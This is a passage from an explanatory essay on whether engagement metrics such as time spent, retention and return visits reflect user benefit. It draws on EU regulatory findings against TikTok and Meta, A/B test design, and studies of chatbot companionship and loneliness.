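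*Can't Stop* (2026) compared a reminder of this kind with gradual interference, which was meant to make scrolling steadily harder so that people would stop without an abrupt interruption. One version slowly covered the screen with 3,000 spots, 90 percent of which appeared in the last 30 seconds, and another used vibration. The interference reached full strength after about three and a half minutes.

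Both studies recorded how long people kept scrolling after the intervention. That is a good measure of whether the friction gets people to stop, but it doesn't show whether stopping benefited them, because someone might close the app out of irritation and open another. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare sleep, mood or later regret between people with and without the friction.

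### Addictive design as a legal risk

The European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, has objected to these features without waiting for such a comparison. Isola explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) that the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to diligently assess the risks their design creates (Article 34) and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them (Article 35). A platform can break these rules by neglecting a risk, so the Commission doesn't have to show how much autoplay lowered anyone's wellbeing.

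The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender as addictive features. The Commission said that a constant supply of new content puts users on "autopilot" and can lead to compulsive use. It also said that TikTok disregarded warning signs, including how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender.

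The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) followed on 10 July, with similar objections to Meta's products. The Commission asked Meta to turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, though users who want them could presumably still turn them on. It also asked for a recommender less oriented towards engagement. In both sets of findings, the Commission described the companies' existing time-management tools as too easy to dismiss.

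The European Commission went further on 6 November with *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, which concerns how the feed shows users more of whatever they have interacted with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, officials want recommendations to follow what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They focused on legal videos that didn't break TikTok's own rules, on the theory that the harm comes from repetition. Officials kept the testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, which also makes the evidence harder for outsiders to check.

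Both companies reject the accusations. A TikTok spokesperson called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). Meta said the July findings ignored steps it had already taken to protect teenagers, such as Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day (ABC News, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive*, 2026).

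None of these findings is a final ruling. In mid-November, Dittmer (2026) still described the latest findings against TikTok as preliminary in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, and argued for binding rules instead of quick fixes. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. In September it proposed a KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

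The Commission's approach makes sense as a precaution, since the companies control most of the data and a good experiment could take years. But its criticism that Meta's tools don't meaningfully reduce use risks repeating the platforms' mistake of treating minutes as a measure of benefit, this time by assuming that fewer are better. If regulators judge a screen-time break by how many minutes it removes, a company could satisfy them without benefiting users, by offering breaks that send people to another app, as happened with the time freed from Instagram.

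### What to randomize

An experiment has to randomize the feature that adds time on the platform separately from anything that makes that time better. Suppose a platform randomly divides its users into four groups, one for each combination of autoplay (on or off) and recommendations (old or better). The table shows invented results for daily use and for user benefit, as measured by a separate survey.

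| | Autoplay off | Autoplay on |
|---|---|---|
| Old recommendations | 30 minutes, benefit 10 | 36 minutes, benefit 9 |
| Better recommendations | 36 minutes, benefit 13 | 43 minutes, benefit 11.5 |

Each change on its own adds 6 minutes, but autoplay lowers benefit by 1 and the recommendations raise it by 3. A team that launched both together would see use rise by 13 minutes and benefit rise by 1.5, and might conclude that longer use helps people, even though users would have been better off with the recommendations alone.

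Dividing the change in benefit by the change in minutes doesn't measure the value of an added minute. The result is a loss of one sixth per minute for autoplay and a gain of one half per minute for the recommendations. The second figure is misleading because better recommendations also improve the 30 minutes that people would have spent anyway. To measure the effect of added time alone, the team would have to vary something that affects only when people stop, such as where natural breaks fall in the same sequence of videos.

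*WatchLens* (2026), a system for running video experiments, can test one change to a platform at a time. A trial with 30 students changed the recommendations beside the video being watched and kept the feed, catalogue and interface the same. Each student had two days of varied recommendations and two days of similar ones, in either order. Participants had to use the system for at least 20 minutes a day, so the trial couldn't show whether either version would have drawn people in. It also couldn't show whether either version helped them, because its measure was the number of videos watched per session. The same design could test both if participants chose freely when to watch and answered a survey about benefit.

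The survey should go to everyone in each group, including people who have stopped using the app. If autoplay drives away the users it harms most, surveying only those who remain will make autoplay look better than it is. The researchers also need to know which activities the extra time in the app replaced, as the phone tracking in the 2020 deactivation study showed.

A team that suspects a feature is harmful can test this by removing it for randomly chosen users rather than adding it. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10 percent of its users. One member of that group, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The changes might not have saved him, but withholding a protection from a control group may put lives at risk.

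Experiments on social products may need to randomize whole schools or towns. A teenager who quits Instagram without her friends may miss invitations they still send there, while a whole class that quits together might arrange its parties some other way. An experiment on individuals would then underestimate how much the group could gain by quitting.

The change also has to be large enough for its effect to be detectable. Facebook users in the tracked control group of the 2020 study averaged 51 minutes a day, so a version that raised use by 1 percent would add about half a minute. If harm were proportional to time, emotional state would fall by about 0.0008 standard deviations, based on the Facebook result. An A/B test with the usual settings would need about 23 million people in each arm to detect that. Turning autoplay off completely for several months would probably be a better test than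 adding up the wellbeing results of a hundred small launches.

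## When is heavy use a sign of distress or an unmet need?

People sometimes use a product more because something has gone wrong. A search engine may give poor answers, so people have to search again. Or the problem may be elsewhere in a person's life, as when a man who has just lost his wife talks to a chatbot until three in the morning. Use goes up in both cases, and a team that looks only at the amount of use can't tell that anything is wrong.

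### Poor search results and rising revenue

A bug in an A/B test once caused Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to show some users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. People searched again because they hadn't found what they wanted. They also clicked on more ads, because the poor results made the ads relatively more relevant.

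Bing's executives had made the company's share of all searches and its revenue per search two of their main goals, so the bug looked like progress. Kohavi and colleagues compare it to a shop that raises its prices, which can bring in more money until customers go elsewhere. To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

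In an A/B test, the experimenters decide how many users see each version, so the first factor can't favor either one. A better version should raise sessions per user, assuming satisfied people return, and lower queries per session, provided people still finish what they came to do. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key metric for judging experiments. This table uses invented figures to show why the choice of metric matters.

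| Version | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Poor ranking, first month | 10 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Poor ranking, after some people leave | 9 | 2.2 | 19.8 |
| Better ranking | 11 | 1.6 | 17.6 |

The better ranking scores 12 percent lower on queries and 10 percent higher on sessions. Any product that solves problems quickly will also tend to score lower on a metric that counts the user's effort. For example, a chatbot that settles a tax question in two messages will have shorter conversations than one that needs twelve.

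Fewer queries can also be a bad sign, because someone who sees nonsense results and gives up has a short session. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count completed tasks, but these are hard to identify in a log. Bing also kept counting revenue. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a later book by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, the company weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience, because a team that pursued revenue alone might fill the site with ads.

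Sessions per user suits a search engine because a frustrated searcher can easily switch to a competitor. The metric less clearly suits a chatbot that people turn to when they are lonely. They may return because the last conversation helped, or because they are still lonely.

### Need as a common cause

Loneliness usually begins outside the product, unlike the need for more searches that Bing's bug created. Loneliness lowers wellbeing and can also make people use a chatbot more, so the causal diagram is *wellbeing ← need → use*. This is the shared-cause structure from Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, except that here the need lowers wellbeing and raises use.

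A small model shows how misleading the resulting data can be. Let N stand for a person's need, with variance 1. Use depends on need and on chance, which also has variance 1 and is independent of need. Each unit of need lowers wellbeing by 1, and each unit of use raises it by 0.3:

use = N + chance

wellbeing = −N + 0.3 × use.

The slope of wellbeing on use is their covariance divided by the variance of use. The variance of use is 1 + 1 = 2. Need contributes −1 to the covariance and the product's help contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, for a total of −0.4. The slope is therefore −0.4/2 = −0.2.

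So each extra unit of use is associated with 0.2 less wellbeing, even though the product helps everyone who uses it. Someone whose use is one unit higher has, on average, half a unit more need. That need lowers their wellbeing by 0.5, and the extra use raises it by only 0.3.

Researchers usually try to solve this problem by comparing people with the same level of need. If they could measure need perfectly, they would recover the true effect of 0.3. But if they use a loneliness questionnaire and half of the variation in its scores is error, the adjusted slope is 0.3 − 1/3, or about −0.03, so the product still looks slightly harmful. If only a fifth of the variation is error, the slope is 0.13, which has the right sign but is less than half the true effect.

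The same arithmetic can make a harmful product look helpful. Suppose good health, rather than need, drives use, because healthy people have more energy for a new hobby. If health raises both use and wellbeing by one unit, and each unit of use lowers wellbeing by 0.3, the observed slope is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. Researchers therefore can't tell from a correlation between use and wellbeing whether a product does harm or good. They would have to change use without changing need, for example by choosing at random who gets an extra unit.

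### What the 28-day trial randomized

In their four-week trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 participants to one of three chatbot modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything they liked), making nine groups of about 109 people. They did not randomize how long people talked.

Over 28 days, participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from about 1 minute to almost 28 minutes. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end.

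Lonelier people may have chosen to talk longer, as they do in the model, where use helps. Adjusting for how lonely people felt at the start would only partly correct for this, because need can change during the study. A participant whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, regardless of the chatbot's effect on them.

Every participant also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one. If average loneliness had fallen over the four weeks, the cause might have been the chatbot or the approach of spring. We also can't learn much from the trial about people who talk to a chatbot for hours, because its heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. OpenAI's study of power users covered heavier use, but those people too had chosen how much to talk.

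### What people use companions for

Need may affect what people use a chatbot for more than how long they use it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026). People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say they used the chatbots mainly for companionship, but the researchers found no evidence that these people used the chatbots more intensively overall.

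Intensive users had higher wellbeing than other users, while people who used the product mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing. A team that measured only intensity of use would have seen only the first result.

The researchers' measure of intensity also covers more than time spent. It includes how far chatbots have become part of someone's daily routine and how proud that person is to use them, so enthusiastic users may score highly partly because they are cheerful. Among the 237 participants who shared their chat histories, the researchers found no significant link between intensity and wellbeing.

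The gap in wellbeing between companionship users and others was wider among intensive users. The coefficients suggest that intensive companionship users had about the same wellbeing as less intensive ones. Among people with other main purposes, wellbeing rose by 0.30 for each standard deviation of intensity, while among companionship users the figure was 0.30 − 0.31, or practically zero. This difference between the groups was absent when the researchers identified companionship users from their own descriptions of the relationship.

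In a Stanford study of AI companions, more intense use went with higher wellbeing, particularly among people with small social networks. The estimated gain in wellbeing per standard deviation of intensity was 0.36 for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 for people whose networks were one standard deviation larger. Intense users with small networks did have below-average wellbeing, but the regression suggests that their small networks account for it. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says instead that intense use among these people went with poor wellbeing.

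Zhang and colleagues interpret the same result as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends. The data are consistent with both interpretations. The researchers also tested whether companionship with a chatbot made up for a small social network, and found no evidence that it did. The survey was conducted at one point in time, and they accept that lower wellbeing may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, as well as the reverse.

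Asking people why they use a chatbot would help, but their answers may be incomplete. Only 11.8 percent chose companionship as their main purpose, yet 51 percent described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Some of that was probably role-play, but a company that offered extra support only to people who said they wanted a companion would still miss many others who had come to see their chatbot as one.

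### Following people for a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show what changed first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They surveyed each person four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

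Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but use didn't significantly predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn suggest that loneliness may lead people to chatbots and that chatbots may then make it worse. They call the analysis exploratory and advise caution, which seems right because the evidence for each effect comes from a different measure.

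*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a second study of Character.AI users, surveyed 1,182 people and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of about 12 months. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and they also used the chatbots more for companionship a year later. People who start using a chatbot for another reason may therefore come to use it for companionship.

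After the researchers controlled for earlier wellbeing and later use, use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. They found small indirect links through continued use, of −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations. An effect of −0.03 would move someone from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 49th. Continued users also spent less time with other people in person, which the researchers suggest explains most of the difference in wellbeing.

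But the order of events is uncertain. The researchers measured continued use, time with other people and final wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. Someone who became depressed in the tenth month might then see friends less and talk to chatbots more, and the data would look much the same. The study's main models also don't estimate whether low wellbeing at the start leads to heavier use later.

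Nearly 63 percent of the original participants didn't complete the second survey, mostly because about 60 percent were no longer active on the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had been less intensive users at the start and had reported lower wellbeing. The researchers applied a statistical correction for these differences, but it couldn't account for reasons they didn't measure. If people who found a partner or a new job were less likely to answer, the study would miss some of those who were doing well.

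### Relief tonight and loneliness next month

Experiments suggest a chatbot can make someone feel less lonely for a while. De Freitas and colleagues found that one conversation with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos, according to Cave's online guide *Do AI companions help with loneliness?* The relief recurred over a week of daily use and seemed to come from feeling heard.

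Longer trials have been less encouraging. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared 21 days of daily conversation with a companion chatbot with 21 days of word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial's 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were found to be more habit-forming than the companion. This is some evidence against the assumption that companions are unusually addictive, though people who join a trial may not be the ones most at risk.

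Li, Folk and colleagues compared daily contact with a supportive chatbot to daily contact with a randomly chosen human peer. beSpacific reported the result under the headline *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. But a stranger isn't always available at three in the morning, so the chatbot may still be better than nothing when people most want company.

People can get short-term relief from a chatbot without any lasting change. Suppose a woman rates her loneliness at 6 out of 10 every evening before talking to a chatbot. After an hour of conversation her rating falls to 4, but by the next evening it is back at 6. Surveys before and after each conversation would show 30 improvements in a month. A monthly survey, taken before she opens the app, would show none. Both results would be accurate, and the 30 easier evenings would be a real benefit.

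Suppose she joins a choir instead. Her loneliness falls to 4 and stays there, and she talks to the chatbot only twice that month. Her conversations have dropped by 93 percent because she is better off. If the chatbot had suggested the choir, that would have helped her more than further soothing conversations, but the suggestion would have looked like a failure on engagement metrics.

Relief could also harm users later if it replaces contact with people. A two-year study led by Aalto University, which compared social media data without random assignment, found some evidence of this. But *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* stresses that the effects depend heavily on context.

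### Two weeks without AI

In a recent experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop. The researchers randomly assigned them to have more than thirty AI assistants blocked for either 14 days or one day, so differences in need before the experiment can't explain the results.

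Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. That group also reported more social support and met more people in person, and didn't spend significantly less time working. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing.

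About 84 percent of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they weren't mainly people looking for a companion. When participants described how their social lives had changed, some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. Asking a chatbot about a recipe may save someone time but also replace a call to their mother.

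The experiment is good evidence that everyday use can increase loneliness slightly, but the result may not apply to people who depend on a chatbot for company. If someone talks to almost nobody else, two weeks without the chatbot could make them lonelier. Participants also reported their own loneliness and knew whether they had given up AI, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected.

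The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment, at 0.16 standard deviations. That estimate is less certain because only 442 people answered the last survey (76 percent of those who had given up AI for two weeks and 66 percent of the others).

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that minutes of use identify the people who are worse off for using AI. The fall in loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but no larger among those who reported spending more time with AI each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of their day.

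### Need, use, or a loop

The link between heavy use and loneliness could mean that loneliness increases use, that use worsens loneliness, or both. The first explanation has reasonable support when people use chatbots for companionship. People with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and in Folk and Dunn's study a lack of social connection came before increased use. The stronger experiment supports the second explanation, but the effect was small and the participants mostly used AI for work.

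There is less evidence for a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots, see other people less and become lonelier still, which Stanford HAI's article describes as a possible "vicious circle". To establish this, researchers would need to show in the same people that loneliness leads to chatbot use and that chatbot use increases loneliness, preferably with the same measure of loneliness.

Even if both steps occur, the loop may be weak. Suppose each unit of need adds *a* units of use, and each unit of use adds *k* units of need the following week. Any need from outside the loop is eventually multiplied by 1/(1 − *ak*). If *a* is 1 and *k* is 0.5, the need doubles. If both are 0.1, it grows by about 1 percent. The small average effects in these studies make a strong loop unlikely for most people, though it could still be severe for a few users.

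A metric that counts all use as success can mislead a team whichever explanation is right. The table shows the eventual changes in one example of each explanation, again assuming that each unit of use directly helps by 0.3. In the last two rows, each unit of use also adds 0.5 units of need the following week.

| Explanation | What changes | Use | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need causes use | The product helps solve the problem, so need falls by 1 | −1 | +0.7 |
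| Use worsens need | Reminders add 1 unit of use | +1 | −0.2 |
| Each feeds the other | Reminders add 0.5 units of use, and the extra need adds another 0.5 | +1 | −0.2 |

The team would reject a version that makes people much better off in the first row and launch reminders that make them worse off in the other two. The loop's harm is especially easy to miss because it arrives late. In the first week, the reminders add half a unit of use and no extra need, so wellbeing rises by 0.15. A one-week A/B test would therefore support the launch, even if it included a wellbeing survey.

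Higher use isn't always a bad sign. If need causes use and the product helps, a change that makes it easier to reach, such as a faster app, could raise both use and wellbeing. But the same increase in use could come from a lonely winter that raises everyone's need by one unit. Use would then rise by 1 and wellbeing would fall by 0.7, although the product didn't cause the fall and even made it smaller. If the widower finds a friend who will answer the phone at three in the morning, he may never open the app again, and his departure will look the same in the log as that of someone who gave up on it.

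## Do retention and return visits avoid the faults of time spent?

Retention and return visits avoid some of the faults of time spent, especially those that arise during a session. A viewer who falls asleep while videos keep playing adds hours to time spent but only one visit. But these metrics have their own faults, because people come back to a product for many reasons besides having benefited from it last time.

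### Deciding to open the app

Opening an app is usually more deliberate than letting the next video play. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the forward-looking self decides whether to open the app, so Ines comes back only if she expects the visit to be at least as good as anything else she could do.

Her return doesn't show how much better she expects it to be. She kept visiting as the shorter countdown cut her utility from 5 to 0. Retention gives an earlier warning when a product has many users, because people with better alternatives leave sooner. Suppose again that v is 2 and q is 0.8, and that users' outside options are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

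| Moreishness p | Items per session | Share of people who visit | Items per person, counting those who stay away | Average benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 83% | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 63% | 5 | 3.1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |

Session length doubles, and total viewing stays the same because longer sessions make up for the lost visitors. Only the share of people who visit falls along with benefit. The share matches benefit exactly because outside options are evenly spread, but with a different spread it would still fall when benefit falls, as long as people foresee how their sessions will go.

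Retention also limits the influence of heavy users. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 people accounted for 69 percent of the minutes, but they would make up only 10 percent of retained users. A count of return visits lacks this advantage, because someone who opens an app 40 times a day is counted 40 times.

A team that cares about long-term use may even have a reason to shorten sessions. Saig and Rosenfeld's *Learning to Take a Break* proposes learning when each user should pause, because pushing people to consume more can make them burn out and leave.

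### Inferring value from the timing of returns

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to work out what content was worth to people from when they come back. The title uses psychologists' name for slow, deliberate thinking, as opposed to the fast, impulsive System 1. The method assumes that the pull of a moreish session wears off quickly, while the pull of a useful one lasts. A person's rate of return at time t is

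λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)].

The sum runs over earlier sessions, and s is the time since each one. μ is the person's base rate of visits. Each session directly triggers α₁ extra visits on average through impulse and α₂ through usefulness, and β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade.

In most of the paper's simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If time is in days and both α's are 0.25, impulse starts four times as strong as usefulness. The two are equal after about 11 hours, and after a day impulse is a fifth as strong. A cooking lesson that brings Ines back two days later therefore counts as more useful than a clip that brings her back within the hour. The method compares many sessions with different content to estimate what appeals to each of her selves, then recommends what appeals to the deliberate one.

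Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data can separate the two effects, but the proof needs strong assumptions. One is that what a person sees doesn't depend on when they returned before, which rules out a feed that keeps adjusting to recent visits. The experiments in *System-2 Recommenders* used only artificial data generated from the model itself, and the estimates of what users wanted became very inaccurate when both effects faded at the same rate.

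The model also leaves out long-term addiction. If moreish videos create a habit that lasts for months, the method would probably count that habit as lasting value. The paper warns that a platform could increase its daily active users in an undesirable way, by making sessions so engaging that people keep returning on impulse.

### Long conversations or many visits

Session length and return visits can also conflict. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) analysed the complete chat logs of 2,000 people who talked to Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that ran from 2016 to 2019. The tenth of users with the most sessions had shorter conversations than average, and the tenth with the longest conversations had fewer sessions. A team that wanted long conversations would therefore cater to different people from one that wanted frequent visits.

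Brinkman and Grudin say these correlations can't show whether shorter conversations would bring people back more often. Zo remembered almost nothing between sessions, so people who had confided in it may have left because it had forgotten them by the next day. They might have stayed with a chatbot with a better memory, however long they talked.

The counting method could also produce this pattern. Suppose every conversation is equally likely to last 10 or 50 exchanges, whoever the user is. Someone with one conversation has a 1 in 2 chance of averaging 50, but someone with five has only a 1 in 32 chance. This is regressional failure, because the users with the highest averages will mostly be people with few conversations, even if length has no effect on whether they return. The study also started a new session after 30 minutes of silence, so a long conversation interrupted by dinner would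 count as two shorter ones.

Longer sessions and more frequent return visits sometimes go together. People who treated Zo as a girlfriend had long conversations (40 exchanges on average) and many of them (10 sessions), while those who mainly used its games and other preset skills had short conversations and few of them. In the recommender study described earlier, people returned sooner after longer sessions.

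### Returning without benefiting

A return shows at most that someone preferred visiting to staying away. A company can therefore raise retention by making it harder to leave. Suppose Ines would gain 3 units of benefit from moving to a better app but lose 5 to the work of rebuilding her playlists there. She stays, and the company can make her more likely to keep staying by making her playlists harder to move, without improving its videos. Todd Yellin of Netflix told Markey on *The Customer Confidential Podcast* that when retention is the metric, the obvious thing to do is to make the "cancel" button harder to notice.

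Notifications prompt visits. Pinterest tested badges, the small marks on an app's icon that signal something new. The badges increased daily active users by 7 percent at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 percent, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop of experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Some of the increase lasted after the novelty wore off, but the test doesn't show whether the extra visits were worth making.

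People also return because they still need help, like the woman who talked to her chatbot far less once she had joined a choir. Zo users who mainly wanted companionship averaged 8.8 sessions, compared with 3.3 to 5.1 for users with other main motives. Many of those looking for a friend seemed to be young people who felt rejected by their peers, though the researchers had no data on age.

### How much of use is habit?

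Someone who has opened an app every morning for a year may keep doing so after it gets worse. In their digital addiction experiment, Allcott and colleagues measured this kind of habit separately from self-control problems.

To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group did, about a fifth of the original reduction. Some of people's ordinary use therefore appears to depend on how much they used the apps before.

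To measure self-control problems, the researchers let a random group set daily limits on each app, starting the next day. Without being paid to do so, 89 percent set limits, and use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which also suggests that they expected to overuse their phones.

Combining these results with an economic model gives the paper's estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31 percent of social media use. That is an average of 48 minutes a day, but it was under 10 minutes for 22 percent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 percent. A retention metric would count someone from either group as one retained user.

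Allcott and colleagues note that habit doesn't by itself make people worse off, since it can reflect learning or an investment that pays off later. Practising a language every morning is one such habit. They also stress that people can overuse a product and still get a lot of value from it. The experiment measured minutes rather than visits, so it gives only indirect evidence about retention. The limits might have had less effect if the survey hadn't guided people through setting them.

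### Staying because everyone else does

Even a fully deliberate return can be a misleading sign of benefit if people come back because their friends are there. Suppose a student's wellbeing would be 10 if an app didn't exist. If everyone else uses it, her wellbeing is 7 if she joins in and 4 if she doesn't. She sensibly opens it every day, although she would rather nobody had it. If a new feature makes non-users feel more left out and lowers the 4 to 2, she becomes less likely to leave but is no better off.

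In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested for this situation with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked the students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first alone and then together with other participants at their university. The students knew their answers could determine a real offer, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

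| What current users would accept or pay, on average | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit while others stay | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| To quit when others are also asked to quit | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| To have all participants on campus quit, themselves included | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user therefore valued access at $55 but would have paid $24 to be rid of TikTok on campus. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Among users who wished their whole network would leave but kept using the platform, 40 percent on TikTok and 76 percent on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. By contrast, hardly anyone wished that a maps app didn't exist.

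The evidence is less clear about how many people are in the trap. By the payment measure, 60 percent of TikTok users would be better off if everyone quit, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. These figures needn't match, because the payment measure concerns a month without TikTok on campus, which is a much smaller change. On Instagram, only 46 percent of users put a negative value on the platform, so the negative average comes from a minority with strong feelings. Students at the same university may also influence each other more than most users do.

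An A/B test on individual users would miss such a trap, because it can show that the student prefers 7 to 4 but not that she would prefer 10.

### Predicting retention from the first two weeks

Retention also takes a long time to measure. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change to a social media feed can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a two-week test will detect only a little over a quarter of it and need about 13 times as many users as a test of the full effect. Companies therefore look for surrogates, short-term measures that predict the long-term outcome.

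Netflix has built a surrogate by combining several metrics, with weights learned from past experiments. Chou and colleagues report that the company has computed it for 257 A/B tests. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* studied a platform with billions of users. Among people who visited equally often, it looked for patterns in behaviour that predicted who would visit more often five months later.

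In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people right after a video how likely they were to return for more posts like it. The answers predicted next-day retention better than engagement signals or satisfaction questions did. They had a correlation of 0.63 with people's answers about whether a video had been worth their time, so the two questions measure related but different things. The correlation was higher for subjects such as learning and home repairs (0.69) than for subjects such as celebrities and fashion (0.51). People may intend to come back for more celebrity videos without thinking the last one was worth watching.

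Short-term predictions often lead to the right launch decision. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of Netflix data to predict effects on day 63. The predictions led to the same conclusions as the actual day-63 results about 95 percent of the time, but they identified only 65 to 79 percent of the versions that those results would have justified launching. Both figures can be true because most tests find no clear improvement. If 10 of 100 versions deserve to launch, and a rule finds 7 of them and makes no other mistakes, it makes the right decision for 97 of the 100.

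### When the prediction has the wrong sign

A change can improve a surrogate and harm the outcome it is supposed to predict, even though the two are positively correlated. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. In a simple model, the long-term effect has two parts:

long-term effect = b × short-term effect + d,

where b is how much each unit of the short-term measure adds to the long-term outcome, and d is whatever the change does to that outcome by other routes. Suppose clickbait adds 2 visits per user in the first month, and each of these leads to 0.3 more visits in the sixth month. Over time, though, people also learn to distrust the feed, which costs 1 visit. A forecast based on first-month visits predicts a gain of 0.6 in the sixth month, but the result is a loss of 0.4.

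The forecast is even further off if the team estimates b from ordinary user records. People with plenty of free time visit often in both months, which might make each early visit seem to add 0.8 later ones instead of 0.3 and raise the forecast gain to 1.6. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, researchers compared such estimates with the true effects of showing more advertisements. Sigerson and colleagues report that several methods gave biased results, sometimes with the wrong sign.

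A surrogate therefore has to capture every way the change affects the outcome, and the team has to separate the surrogate's effect on the outcome from the effects of other causes, such as free time. The relationship between the surrogate and the outcome also has to hold for the new change. A relationship learned from small adjustments to a feed may not hold for a complete redesign.

Most participants in the workshop thought reversals were rare, and suspected that published cases exaggerate the problem because surprising results are more interesting. Microsoft couldn't find a single experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But many reversals have occurred when companies changed the quality of what they showed:

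- *Facebook's ranking:* One group's feed had fewer safeguards against clickbait and similar content. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
- *Facebook's notifications:* When the company sent only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first. After a year it was higher than in the control group.
- *YouTube:* When the site lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks. By three months it had risen above the level in a comparison group.

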